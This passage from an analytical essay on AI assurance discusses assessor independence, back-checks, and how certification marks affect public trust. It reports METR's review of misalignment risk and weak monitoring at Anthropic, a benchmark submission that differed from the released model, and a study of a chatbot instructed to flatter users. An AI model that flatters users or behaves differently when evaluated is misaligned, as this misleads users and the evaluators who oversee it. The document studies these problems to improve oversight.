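A small company could hardly afford a study of outcomes. In the earlier market example, each sale of a good chatbot left the company and the clinic only £20,000 a year better off in total. If the study cost £400,000 a year, a company with 200 clinics would spend £2,000 per clinic, but one with ten clinics would spend £40,000 per clinic and lose money on every sale. The top tier could end up open only to large companies, even if a smaller rival has a better product.

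Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection about feasibility by pointing out that leading AI laboratories already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records. But those laboratories are among the companies that can most easily afford certification, and most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than whether people are better off. The lower tiers would help small companies more. However, a bottom tier that relies on existing evidence would have many of the faults they find in current schemes, so buyers would have to notice which tier a product had reached.

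The Digital Trust Council published the paper, and one of the paper's authors is affiliated with the Council. Because the Council promotes digital trust, it could gain influence if certification spread. The paper says it endorses no particular scheme, and its criticism of certificates for internal processes is persuasive whoever makes it. Its confident claim that benefits can be measured and rewarded deserves more caution.

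Certifying every benefit may also be unnecessary. An office can see for itself whether a transcription tool saves time, and can cancel its subscription if it doesn't. Certification is more valuable for effects that buyers can't see, such as a missed emergency or an unfair rejection. A health service, for example, could pay for a shared study of several chatbots so that no small company had to fund its own. The study could first track frequent outcomes, such as how long patients with emergencies take to reach a doctor, because this would need far fewer patients than studying serious harm.

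Outcome evidence is easiest to obtain where somebody already records the results. Police and insurers record many serious crashes, so researchers could compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. Hiring software is much harder to judge this way, because nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. An employer could test the software by interviewing a small random sample of the people it rejects along with those it selects, without telling the interviewers which are which. If the interviewers want to hire the same proportion of each group, the software is adding little, even if its maker holds certificates.

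## Independence and competence of the assessors

A certificate that covers the right claim is still worth little if the assessor missed a serious fault or failed to report one. Premise 5 of the argument for assurance is that assessors are competent enough to find faults and independent enough to report them. The British focus groups asked for independent checks, but independence takes several forms. An assessor with no financial tie to a company may still depend on it for information.

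### Pay, scope, access and publication

In most schemes, the company that wants a certificate chooses the assessor and pays the fee, so a strict assessor can lose business to a lenient one. The assessor may also hope to sell the client other services. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. Nobody can show that the fees led Andersen to approve the accounts, but a partner who challenged them would have put $52 million a year at risk.

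An assessor's staff can also have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, overlook recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, and allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company whose model is being tested might go easy on it even if the company has never paid them.

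An assessor also needs some say over what to examine. In 2020, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired a firm to audit it for bias. The audit covered only assessments for applicants early in their careers, but HireVue announced that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. A reader could easily have taken this to cover every use of the software. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit covers and what it actually covers. ACCA, an accountancy body, recommends addressing such gaps in AI assessments.

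Some outside assessors help with a company's testing rather than check its claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, describes assessments meant mainly to give a developer extra expertise or capacity during busy periods of testing. This can make a product safer, but the assessor is then working as part of the company's team. A buyer who reads only that "third parties tested the model" can't tell whether anyone tried to disprove the company's claims.

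Even assessors who are under no pressure often have too little access. If the symptom chatbot's maker chooses which conversations an assessor may read, an honest assessor could report a miss rate that is far too low. DSIT reports that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need, because clients worry about trade secrets or have kept poor records. One technical solution is a secure environment in which an assessor can test a system without taking a copy of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this.

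The prospect of future access can also influence an assessor. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's rules can't prevent this, since an evaluator may fear that a critical report will be its last. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, an AI safety research group, writes that being shut out by developers would disappoint the group but not threaten its existence. A firm that only assesses AI products is in a much weaker position.

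An assessor may find a fault and be unable to tell anyone. HireVue let people download its audit report only if they agreed not to share it. A company that controls publication can also commission several assessments and publish only the favourable ones. If three independent assessors each have a 20% chance of missing a certain fault, the company has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report. A public register where assessors record each job before starting it would reveal missing reports, much as clinical trial registers reveal unpublished trials.

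### Factories that chose their own auditors

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a randomised trial in 2013 that tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute needed a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

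The economists worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the economists randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers who worked for neither the factory nor the auditor then repeated a random sample of the measurements (a back-check). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

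Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests that auditors were inventing or adjusting numbers to let their clients pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and were more honest about the factories in the reformed group, which is good evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

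The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, because an auditor who can't lose a client can still save effort by making up the numbers.

### What carries over to AI

The old system in Gujarat closely resembles how companies buy AI assurance today. In both, clients choose and pay their assessors, and a small change to a reported number can turn a fail into a pass. If the chatbot has to catch 98% of emergencies in a test with 400, it can miss at most eight. A laboratory could pass a product that missed nine by regrading one miss as a success.

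Back-checks should be easier for software than for factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest auditors may get different readings. A certifier can keep the version of the chatbot that it tested, and another laboratory can test the same version on new cases. If the first laboratory found six misses in 400 emergencies and the second finds ten, the difference could easily be chance, but if the second finds 25, somebody should investigate the first laboratory.

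Not every assessment needs a back-check. Suppose a certifier would lose £50,000 of future business by failing a client, but would lose its accreditation, worth £1 million in business, if it were caught passing a bad product. A certifier that cared only about money would be honest if the chance of getting caught were above 5%. If back-checks expose half of all false passes, checking a little over one certificate in ten is enough. Retesting the chatbot costs about £50,000 in doctors' time, so back-checks at this rate add about £5,000 to the average cost of a certificate. A small certifier with only £200,000 of business at stake would need back-checks on more than half of its certificates.

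The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job, so companies could no longer choose a lenient one. However, the fees would be optional, and companies with something to hide are the least likely to opt in.

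Some features of the Gujarat trial would be hard to reproduce in AI assessment. Engineers agree on how to measure particles in a chimney, but two honest assessors can disagree about whether the same hiring software is fair unless the standard defines fairness. Without that definition, a disagreement found in a back-check would not show that anyone had lied.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a supply of auditors who could inspect any of them. Far fewer people can assess a medical chatbot, and fewer still can assess the most capable models. An assessor may need months to learn how a product works, so replacing the assessor every year would waste much of that effort. A clearinghouse could choose at random among assessors with the right expertise and assign them for three years at a time.

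The factories had a reason to care about an honest report because Gujarat's regulator could fine or close them. If no authority acts on a bad report about an AI product and no customer sees it, the company may ignore it.

### Eight visits to an implant maker

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, certified PIP's quality system. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. A court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

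TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued in court that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Under the ruling, national law governs when a patient can claim damages from a notified body.

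National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in another patient's case in 2020 it held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, the Paris court of appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

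PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but the case doesn't show that the fee made the certifier lenient. A certifier with no interest in PIP's success could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and looked only at what PIP showed it. European law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years.

An AI company can switch products more easily than an implant maker can. It could send an assessor a careful, expensive model and serve ordinary customers a cheaper one under the same name. In 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the Chatbot Arena ranking differed from the one it released to the public. An assessor can guard against this by buying the product anonymously, as an ordinary clinic would, and comparing its answers with those from the official test.

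Making certifiers liable would encourage them to take such precautions, and insurers might refuse to cover incompetent ones. But liability works only if somebody discovers the harm. Surgeons noticed when PIP's implants ruptured, whereas bad advice from a chatbot often goes undetected. Liability might also lead certifiers to refuse to certify unusual products or to charge more, which would hurt small companies most.

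### Learning to assess AI

TÜV Rheinland was an established firm in an old industry, but in AI, customers often can't tell whether a firm is competent. According to DSIT, Britain's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies in 2024, employing an estimated 12,500 people. Some certifications for AI assessors already existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and DSIT found their quality difficult to judge. DSIT also cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

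The September 2025 roadmap considered three ways to raise the quality of assessors. Certifying products was outside its scope.

| Option | What it would show | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify individuals | A person has the necessary skills | Firms can prove that their staff are qualified | Few suitable courses, and no agreed list of skills |
| Certify processes | A firm's method, such as its bias audit, meets a standard | Customers get a more consistent service | Slow and expensive, and good methods keep changing |
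| Accredit firms | A firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Customers can find credible firms, including abroad | Few standards to accredit them against |

DSIT chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options. Certifying a process today could give the impression that experts agree on it when they don't. In cyber security, certification under one well-known scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided against it because of the cost. An AI assessor might replace its method before certification was complete. Individuals can start learning statistics, law and software testing now, and most of this knowledge will still be useful when the methods change.

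Even for individuals, DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive or not very practical. It also concluded that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Few people can do both. A thorough assessment of our chatbot would need at least a doctor, a statistician and someone who understands language models, so it might be more useful to certify specialists and require a firm to assemble the right team.

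Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government launched the planned consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing. DSIT's plan for the first year was a voluntary code of ethics, a list of skills, and an account of the information assessors need from their clients. The last may matter most in the short run, because even an expert can't assess a product without evidence.

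The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) studies whether AI assurance can become a profession, and describes the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc. Supporters of professionalisation think common training and rules would help. One obstacle is that a profession must be able to exclude people. A doctor who loses their licence must stop practising, but anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and someone expelled from a voluntary register can carry on working. Registration would have more effect if public bodies and insurers accepted reports only from registered assessors.

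Qualifications also do little to make assessors independent. Arthur Andersen employed qualified accountants and still approved Enron's misleading accounts. A code of ethics can help an employee who wants to refuse an improper request, but the employee must still be willing to displease both the client and their boss.

UKAS has begun accrediting firms in one area, certification against ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2025, seven firms, including BSI and Schellman, were close to completing the process, and 12 more were applying. UKAS was conducting "witnessed assessments", in which its staff watch certifiers at work, in Britain, the US, China and India. This is a good way to find out whether auditors know how to do an audit, but finding out whether they cut corners when nobody is watching takes unannounced back-checks. Accreditation for this standard also does not show that a firm can measure a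 chatbot's miss rate.

Financial auditing suggests that checks on assessors have to be permanent. The profession is more than a century old and its accountants are licensed, yet in 2023 the American body that oversees auditors found that in 46% of the audits it examined, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The body chooses many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

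### Outsiders inside the largest developers

The companies that build the most capable models have recently let in more outside assessors. This affects ordinary products too, since many chatbots and hiring tools run on these companies' models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

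1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with their findings.

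The accord's stated purpose is to give companies, customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But the accord sets no level of performance, and "as intended" means as the company intended. A chatbot designed to maximise engagement may be operating as intended when it keeps lonely people talking all night.

The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

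Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the narrower criticism that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the external assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that had helped to design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent reviews of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers from such rules, but anyone can confirm the accord's omissions by reading it.

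The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes a new Illinois law as the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which build the most advanced models. The requirement starts in 2028. A legal duty prevents a company from stopping its audits after a bad year, but doesn't by itself guarantee that its auditors will be competent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's audits of hiring tools as too narrow in scope to change much.

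Anthropic has given outsiders unusually close access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI described its arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

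Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The working conditions may be similar, but METR's staff are there with Anthropic's permission rather than under legal authority, as bank examiners are. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

METR's first results under this kind of scrutiny are fairly encouraging about its independence, but less so about the evidence. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable of such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently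 ruling out misalignment".

A certificate with only the words "low risk" would have left out the most important finding, which is that this conclusion depends on limited capabilities and will expire as models improve. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but outsiders can't check this judgement because it draws on examples left out of the public version. METR admitted that it wasn't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Even an independent assessor with good access can be limited by the state of the science. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

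The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of interviews to permanent access, so researchers proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, they have more access to confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they verify claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

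Such a scale would be useful for ordinary products too. TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP would have counted as a low level of assurance because they relied on the client being honest. A clinic might accept a low level for software that books appointments and insist on a higher one for software that decides who needs an ambulance. The levels describe only how thoroughly the auditors checked, so the clinic would also have to read their findings.

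### State inspectors or private firms?

Governments could avoid many of these conflicts by employing assessors directly. A state inspector doesn't need a company's business, and the law can give inspectors the power to arrive without warning, demand records and stop sales. French government inspectors uncovered PIP's fraud, which a private certifier had missed in eight visits. Voters can also hold a government responsible for its inspectors, whereas patients have no say in who runs a certification firm.

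Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people with the expertise to test advanced models. But a government would need many more of them to check every chatbot and hiring tool, at salaries that compete with AI companies'. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. This is a problem for any outsider, including the auditors his accord relies on.

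Inspectors can also miss violations. New York City's department overlooked most of the potential breaches of the hiring law that state auditors found. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, in which the regulator doubled its own inspections of some factories by adding visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves, so the regulator gained little by adding them. Inspectors of AI products would likewise need to choose what to inspect, for example by following up complaints and unusual hospital records.

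Government assessors may also face political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to be independent and expert, and expects more partisan influence on them. It therefore wants private auditors under government oversight. Governments can also want an industry to succeed. The minister's foreword to DSIT's roadmap presents assurance as a way to increase the use of AI and as an industry that could be worth £18.8 billion a year by 2035. An inspector in such a government may feel considerable pressure not to alarm the public about AI, even if they feel little pressure from any one company.

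The European think tank interface recommends that governments fund a market for outside assessments while building up their own capacity. Private firms could do most of the routine testing. A public body would assign them to products, repeat some of their tests without warning and have the power to take dangerous products off the market. It would need a legally protected budget and a duty to publish its findings, so that ministers couldn't easily silence it. For products where one mistake can kill, the public body could do the main assessment itself.

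This would cost far less than inspecting everything, but it would still need a sizeable staff. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Ten people could decide which auditors to trust, but if each back-check took one of them a month, they could do at most 120 a year.

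## What a certification mark does to public confidence

Most patients will never read the assessor's report on a clinic's chatbot. They see a certification mark on the clinic's website, and it looks the same whether the assessment took a year or an afternoon. Premise 6 of the argument for assurance is that people interpret the mark correctly and stop relying on it if the certifier withdraws it.

### What a mark is worth as evidence

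Suppose 60% of symptom chatbots meet the standard, and a certifier passes 95% of those that meet it and 30% of those that do not. If 100 companies each submit a chatbot, 57 of the 60 that meet the standard and 12 of the 40 that do not will get the mark. A patient who sees the mark should therefore be about 83% confident (57/69) that the chatbot meets the standard.

Suppose a laxer certifier passes 70% of unsound chatbots. Then 28 unsound chatbots have the mark, along with 57 sound ones, so the probability that a marked chatbot is sound is 57/85, or about 67%. The patient started at 60%, so this mark should hardly change their mind.

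Before the patient sees the mark, the odds that the chatbot is sound are 60 to 40, or 1.5. For any certifier, seeing the mark multiplies these odds by the pass rate for sound products divided by the pass rate for unsound ones. That ratio is about 3.2 for the strict certifier and 1.4 for the lax one, and it would be 1 for a certifier that passed every product.

The patient mostly needs to know how often unsound products pass. If the strict certifier passed only 80% of sound chatbots, the chance that a certified chatbot is sound would fall only from 83% to 80%. But if it passed no unsound ones, the mark would be conclusive. Back-checks on certifiers could estimate how often unsound products pass, but certification marks don't normally show this rate.

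How useful a label is also depends on the share of good products on the market. A third of the lemons in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues had a good accuracy label. If every good system had one as well, a labelled system was good seven times out of eight in the market where three in ten systems were lemons, but only one time in four where nine in ten were. Someone who picked a labelled system in the second market would have got the right answer about 34% of the time, less often than by tossing a coin. This may be why the label didn't significantly raise earnings in that market.

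### Who asks for a certificate

So far we have assumed that every company applies. In a voluntary scheme, companies choose whether to apply, and those with something to hide may want a mark most. Suppose that companies submit 90% of the unsound chatbots, because their makers need the reassurance a mark provides, but only 30% of the sound ones, because their makers already have good reputations. The table compares this case with the opposite one and with the case where every company applies.

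| Who applies | Certifier | Share of certified chatbots that are sound | Share of uncertified chatbots that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Strict | 83% | 10% |
| Everyone | Lax | 67% | 20% |
| 30% of sound, 90% of unsound | Strict | 61% | 60% |
| 30% of sound, 90% of unsound | Lax | 40% | 74% |
| 90% of sound, 30% of unsound | Lax | 86% | 22% |

The mark is nearly worthless in the third row, even though the certifier is strict, and a patient should treat it as a warning in the fourth.

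Something like the fourth row seems to have happened with privacy seals on websites. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (Edelman, 2006) checked more than 500,000 popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for safety. SiteAdvisor's data showed that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type.

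In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman argues that TRUSTe issued seals without much verification, so the sites that sought them were worse than average. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The required changes may well have improved the sites. But a rejection rate doesn't show whether a certifier rejects the right applicants. The lax certifier in the example above rejects 15% of its applicants. In 2014, TRUSTe settled a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

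A better defence is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were looking at different things. TRUSTe's standards concerned people's informed choice about the use of their personal information, and a site can respect that choice and still be unsafe in other ways. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed this. Still, a shopper who saw the word "trust" on a seal would probably have expected the site to be safer than average, and it was not. (Nor was the seal a good reason to leave, since about 95% of certified sites were fine.)

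An AI mark could avoid this outcome in two ways. Certification could be compulsory, so that makers don't choose whether to seek it. Or it could be voluntary but with hard, expensive tests, so that makers of bad products have little reason to pay for a likely failure and the market moves towards the last row of the table.

### Labels on imaginary products

Most of the evidence on how people respond to AI certification marks comes from hypothetical products. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, representative by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They were then told about the Digital Trust Label, an existing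 Swiss mark for digital services, and rated their trust again as if the AI had earned it.

Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about eight points for the high-stakes uses and about five for the low-stakes ones. These effects are small to medium, at 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations.

People seem to have responded to the label roughly as they should to one from our lax certifier. Ratings rose from 49% to 58%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4 if we treat the ratings as probabilities, though that is a stretch. But no group rated the AI twice without reading about a label in between, so some of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researchers expected when they were asked the same question again.

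*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which only some participants saw a label. In the first, 128 volunteers, mostly recruited through social media, imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applications with an AI system. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale and their intention to use such systems 1.10 points higher. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points, and a label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63.

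The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated two systems in turn. For one group, the first system had the longer label and the second had none. For the other group, neither had a label. The table shows average ratings out of seven.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence, label on first system | 5.06 | 3.92 |
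| Trust in competence, no labels | 4.27 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use, label on first system | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| Intention to use, no labels | 3.40 | 3.32 |

The label raised trust in the first system's competence by about 0.8 points, less than a third of its effect in the second experiment. Participants in the earlier experiments were young and well educated, and many lived in Germany, so the British figure is probably the better guide.

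The label on the first system also lowered trust in the second one's competence by 0.3 points. Whether this loss of trust was sensible depends on who applies for labels. In the first row of the earlier table, only 10% of uncertified chatbots are sound, so patients would be right to avoid them, but in the fourth row they would be avoiding the better products. A start-up with a good chatbot and no money for certification could lose customers as soon as its rivals get a mark. The effect may be weaker in ordinary life, because the researchers stated explicitly that the second system had not received a label, and a company's website is unlikely to say so.

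### A certificate for a robot investor

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in AI systems. Trust was higher among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. They may have judged the seal by its issuer, which would be reasonable because a seal from an incompetent issuer is almost no evidence that a system is good. Some people may also trust institutions and AI systems alike. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, although they understood seals for it the least.

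Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Three groups got an AI adviser called FinBot. The first was told nothing about FinBot's quality, the second was told that TÜV, the well-known German inspection organisation, had certified it, and the third was told that a mathematical proof covered its results. The fourth group got a certified human adviser.

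Average trust in FinBot was 3.16 out of five with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. People invested an average of about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively. These differences weren't significant either, but individual amounts varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the proof could have lowered the average investment by as much as €3,000 or raised it by as much as €12,000.

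The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, even though the researchers also mentioned market conditions as a cause of the returns.

People probably gave the result too much weight. Markets usually rise, so suppose a sound adviser has an 80% chance of making money over five years and an unsound one has a 65% chance. A profit multiplies the odds that the adviser is sound by only 1.2, less than a certificate from our lax certifier does. A loss is stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds by about 0.6, but it is still weaker evidence than a good certificate.

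FinBot's credentials changed only how well participants felt they understood it. Participants rated their understanding of how the adviser worked at 3.30 out of five with the proof, compared with 2.95 with no information. The researchers had explained formal verification only briefly, so some of this understanding may have been an illusion.

### What happens once people use the product

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of a paper from the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, describes an experiment in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87).

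These differences faded with use, and the system's reliability became the main influence on trust. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust further. This roughly supports premise 6, since people changed their minds when the evidence changed. The finding is less reassuring for a product such as our chatbot, whose failures patients often can't recognise.

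Certification also made people using an unreliable system more likely to follow its advice when the advice was correct. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but people who followed all advice more often would also score higher on this measure, and they would follow more bad advice as well.

*Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, another CHI 2026 paper, is based on interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users. According to OwnYourAI, both groups wanted certification of high-risk AI to be mandatory and specific to the context, with real-world testing and frequent checks. The experts also wanted assessors of medical systems to judge how the doctor and the AI perform together. This suggests that lay people want much more from a certificate than a logo when they are interviewed at length, even if they rarely check what a logo stands for.

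### Why the experiments disagree

The descriptions that participants read probably explain much of the difference. De Almeida and colleagues told people that an expert panel had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI, then asked whether they trusted it. Tausch and colleagues told people that FinBot's certificate covered standards and processes but did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. Anyone who believed both statements would trust the first system more and give the second certificate little weight. On this reading, the null result supports premise 6, because people noticed how little the certificate covered.

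The issuer's effect seems less straightforward. TÜV is a household name in Germany, yet its certificate did not raise trust in FinBot, while a certificate from an unnamed foundation raised trust in MyJob. Perhaps a famous issuer can't make up for a certificate's modest scope. Or perhaps people thought that an organisation known for inspecting cars had no special skill in judging investment software.

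It is also unclear whether marks matter more when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect in high-stakes uses, but trust in the low-stakes uses was already high and had less room to rise. De Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned 846 people to high or low stakes and found no difference. Both studies used imaginary stakes. Someone waiting for a real diagnosis might ask who issued the mark, or might be too worried to notice it.

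Most of these experiments also asked for ratings, and even the €100,000 was pretend money. Ratings can change without a change in behaviour, and the reverse may also be possible. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might affect behaviour unconsciously, but their investment figures are too uncertain to support this.

Above all, most of the experiments measured whether a mark raises trust, but not whether trust rises by the right amount, as premise 6 requires. Researchers could easily test this directly by telling one group that the certifier passes 30% of unsound products and another that it passes 70%, then asking both how likely a certified product is to be sound. Participants who put the likelihood at 60% before learning of the certification should answer about 83% in the first group and 67% in the second. The researchers could then announce that the certifier had withdrawn the mark,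 and see who stopped using the product.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A related experiment with warnings suggests that the last step may be difficult. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

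The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these warnings were about as sure that they had been right in the conflict, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no warning.

The contrast is a little less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by nearly as much, 0.09, though only the first effect was statistically significant. The effect on willingness to repair the relationship was much closer to zero, at −0.01.

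A patient might similarly think less of a chatbot that has lost its certificate but still follow its advice. The explicit warnings did, however, make people somewhat less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Marks and warnings may therefore influence which product people choose more than how they treat its advice during a conversation. If so, it would be better to put the mark where the clinic or patient chooses the product than above the chat.

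### Pass marks and traffic lights

A chatbot that misses 1.9% of emergencies and one that misses 0.2% can carry the same pass mark. The mark also gives makers no reason to improve their products once they have passed. A graded label can show the difference, and people respond to grades.

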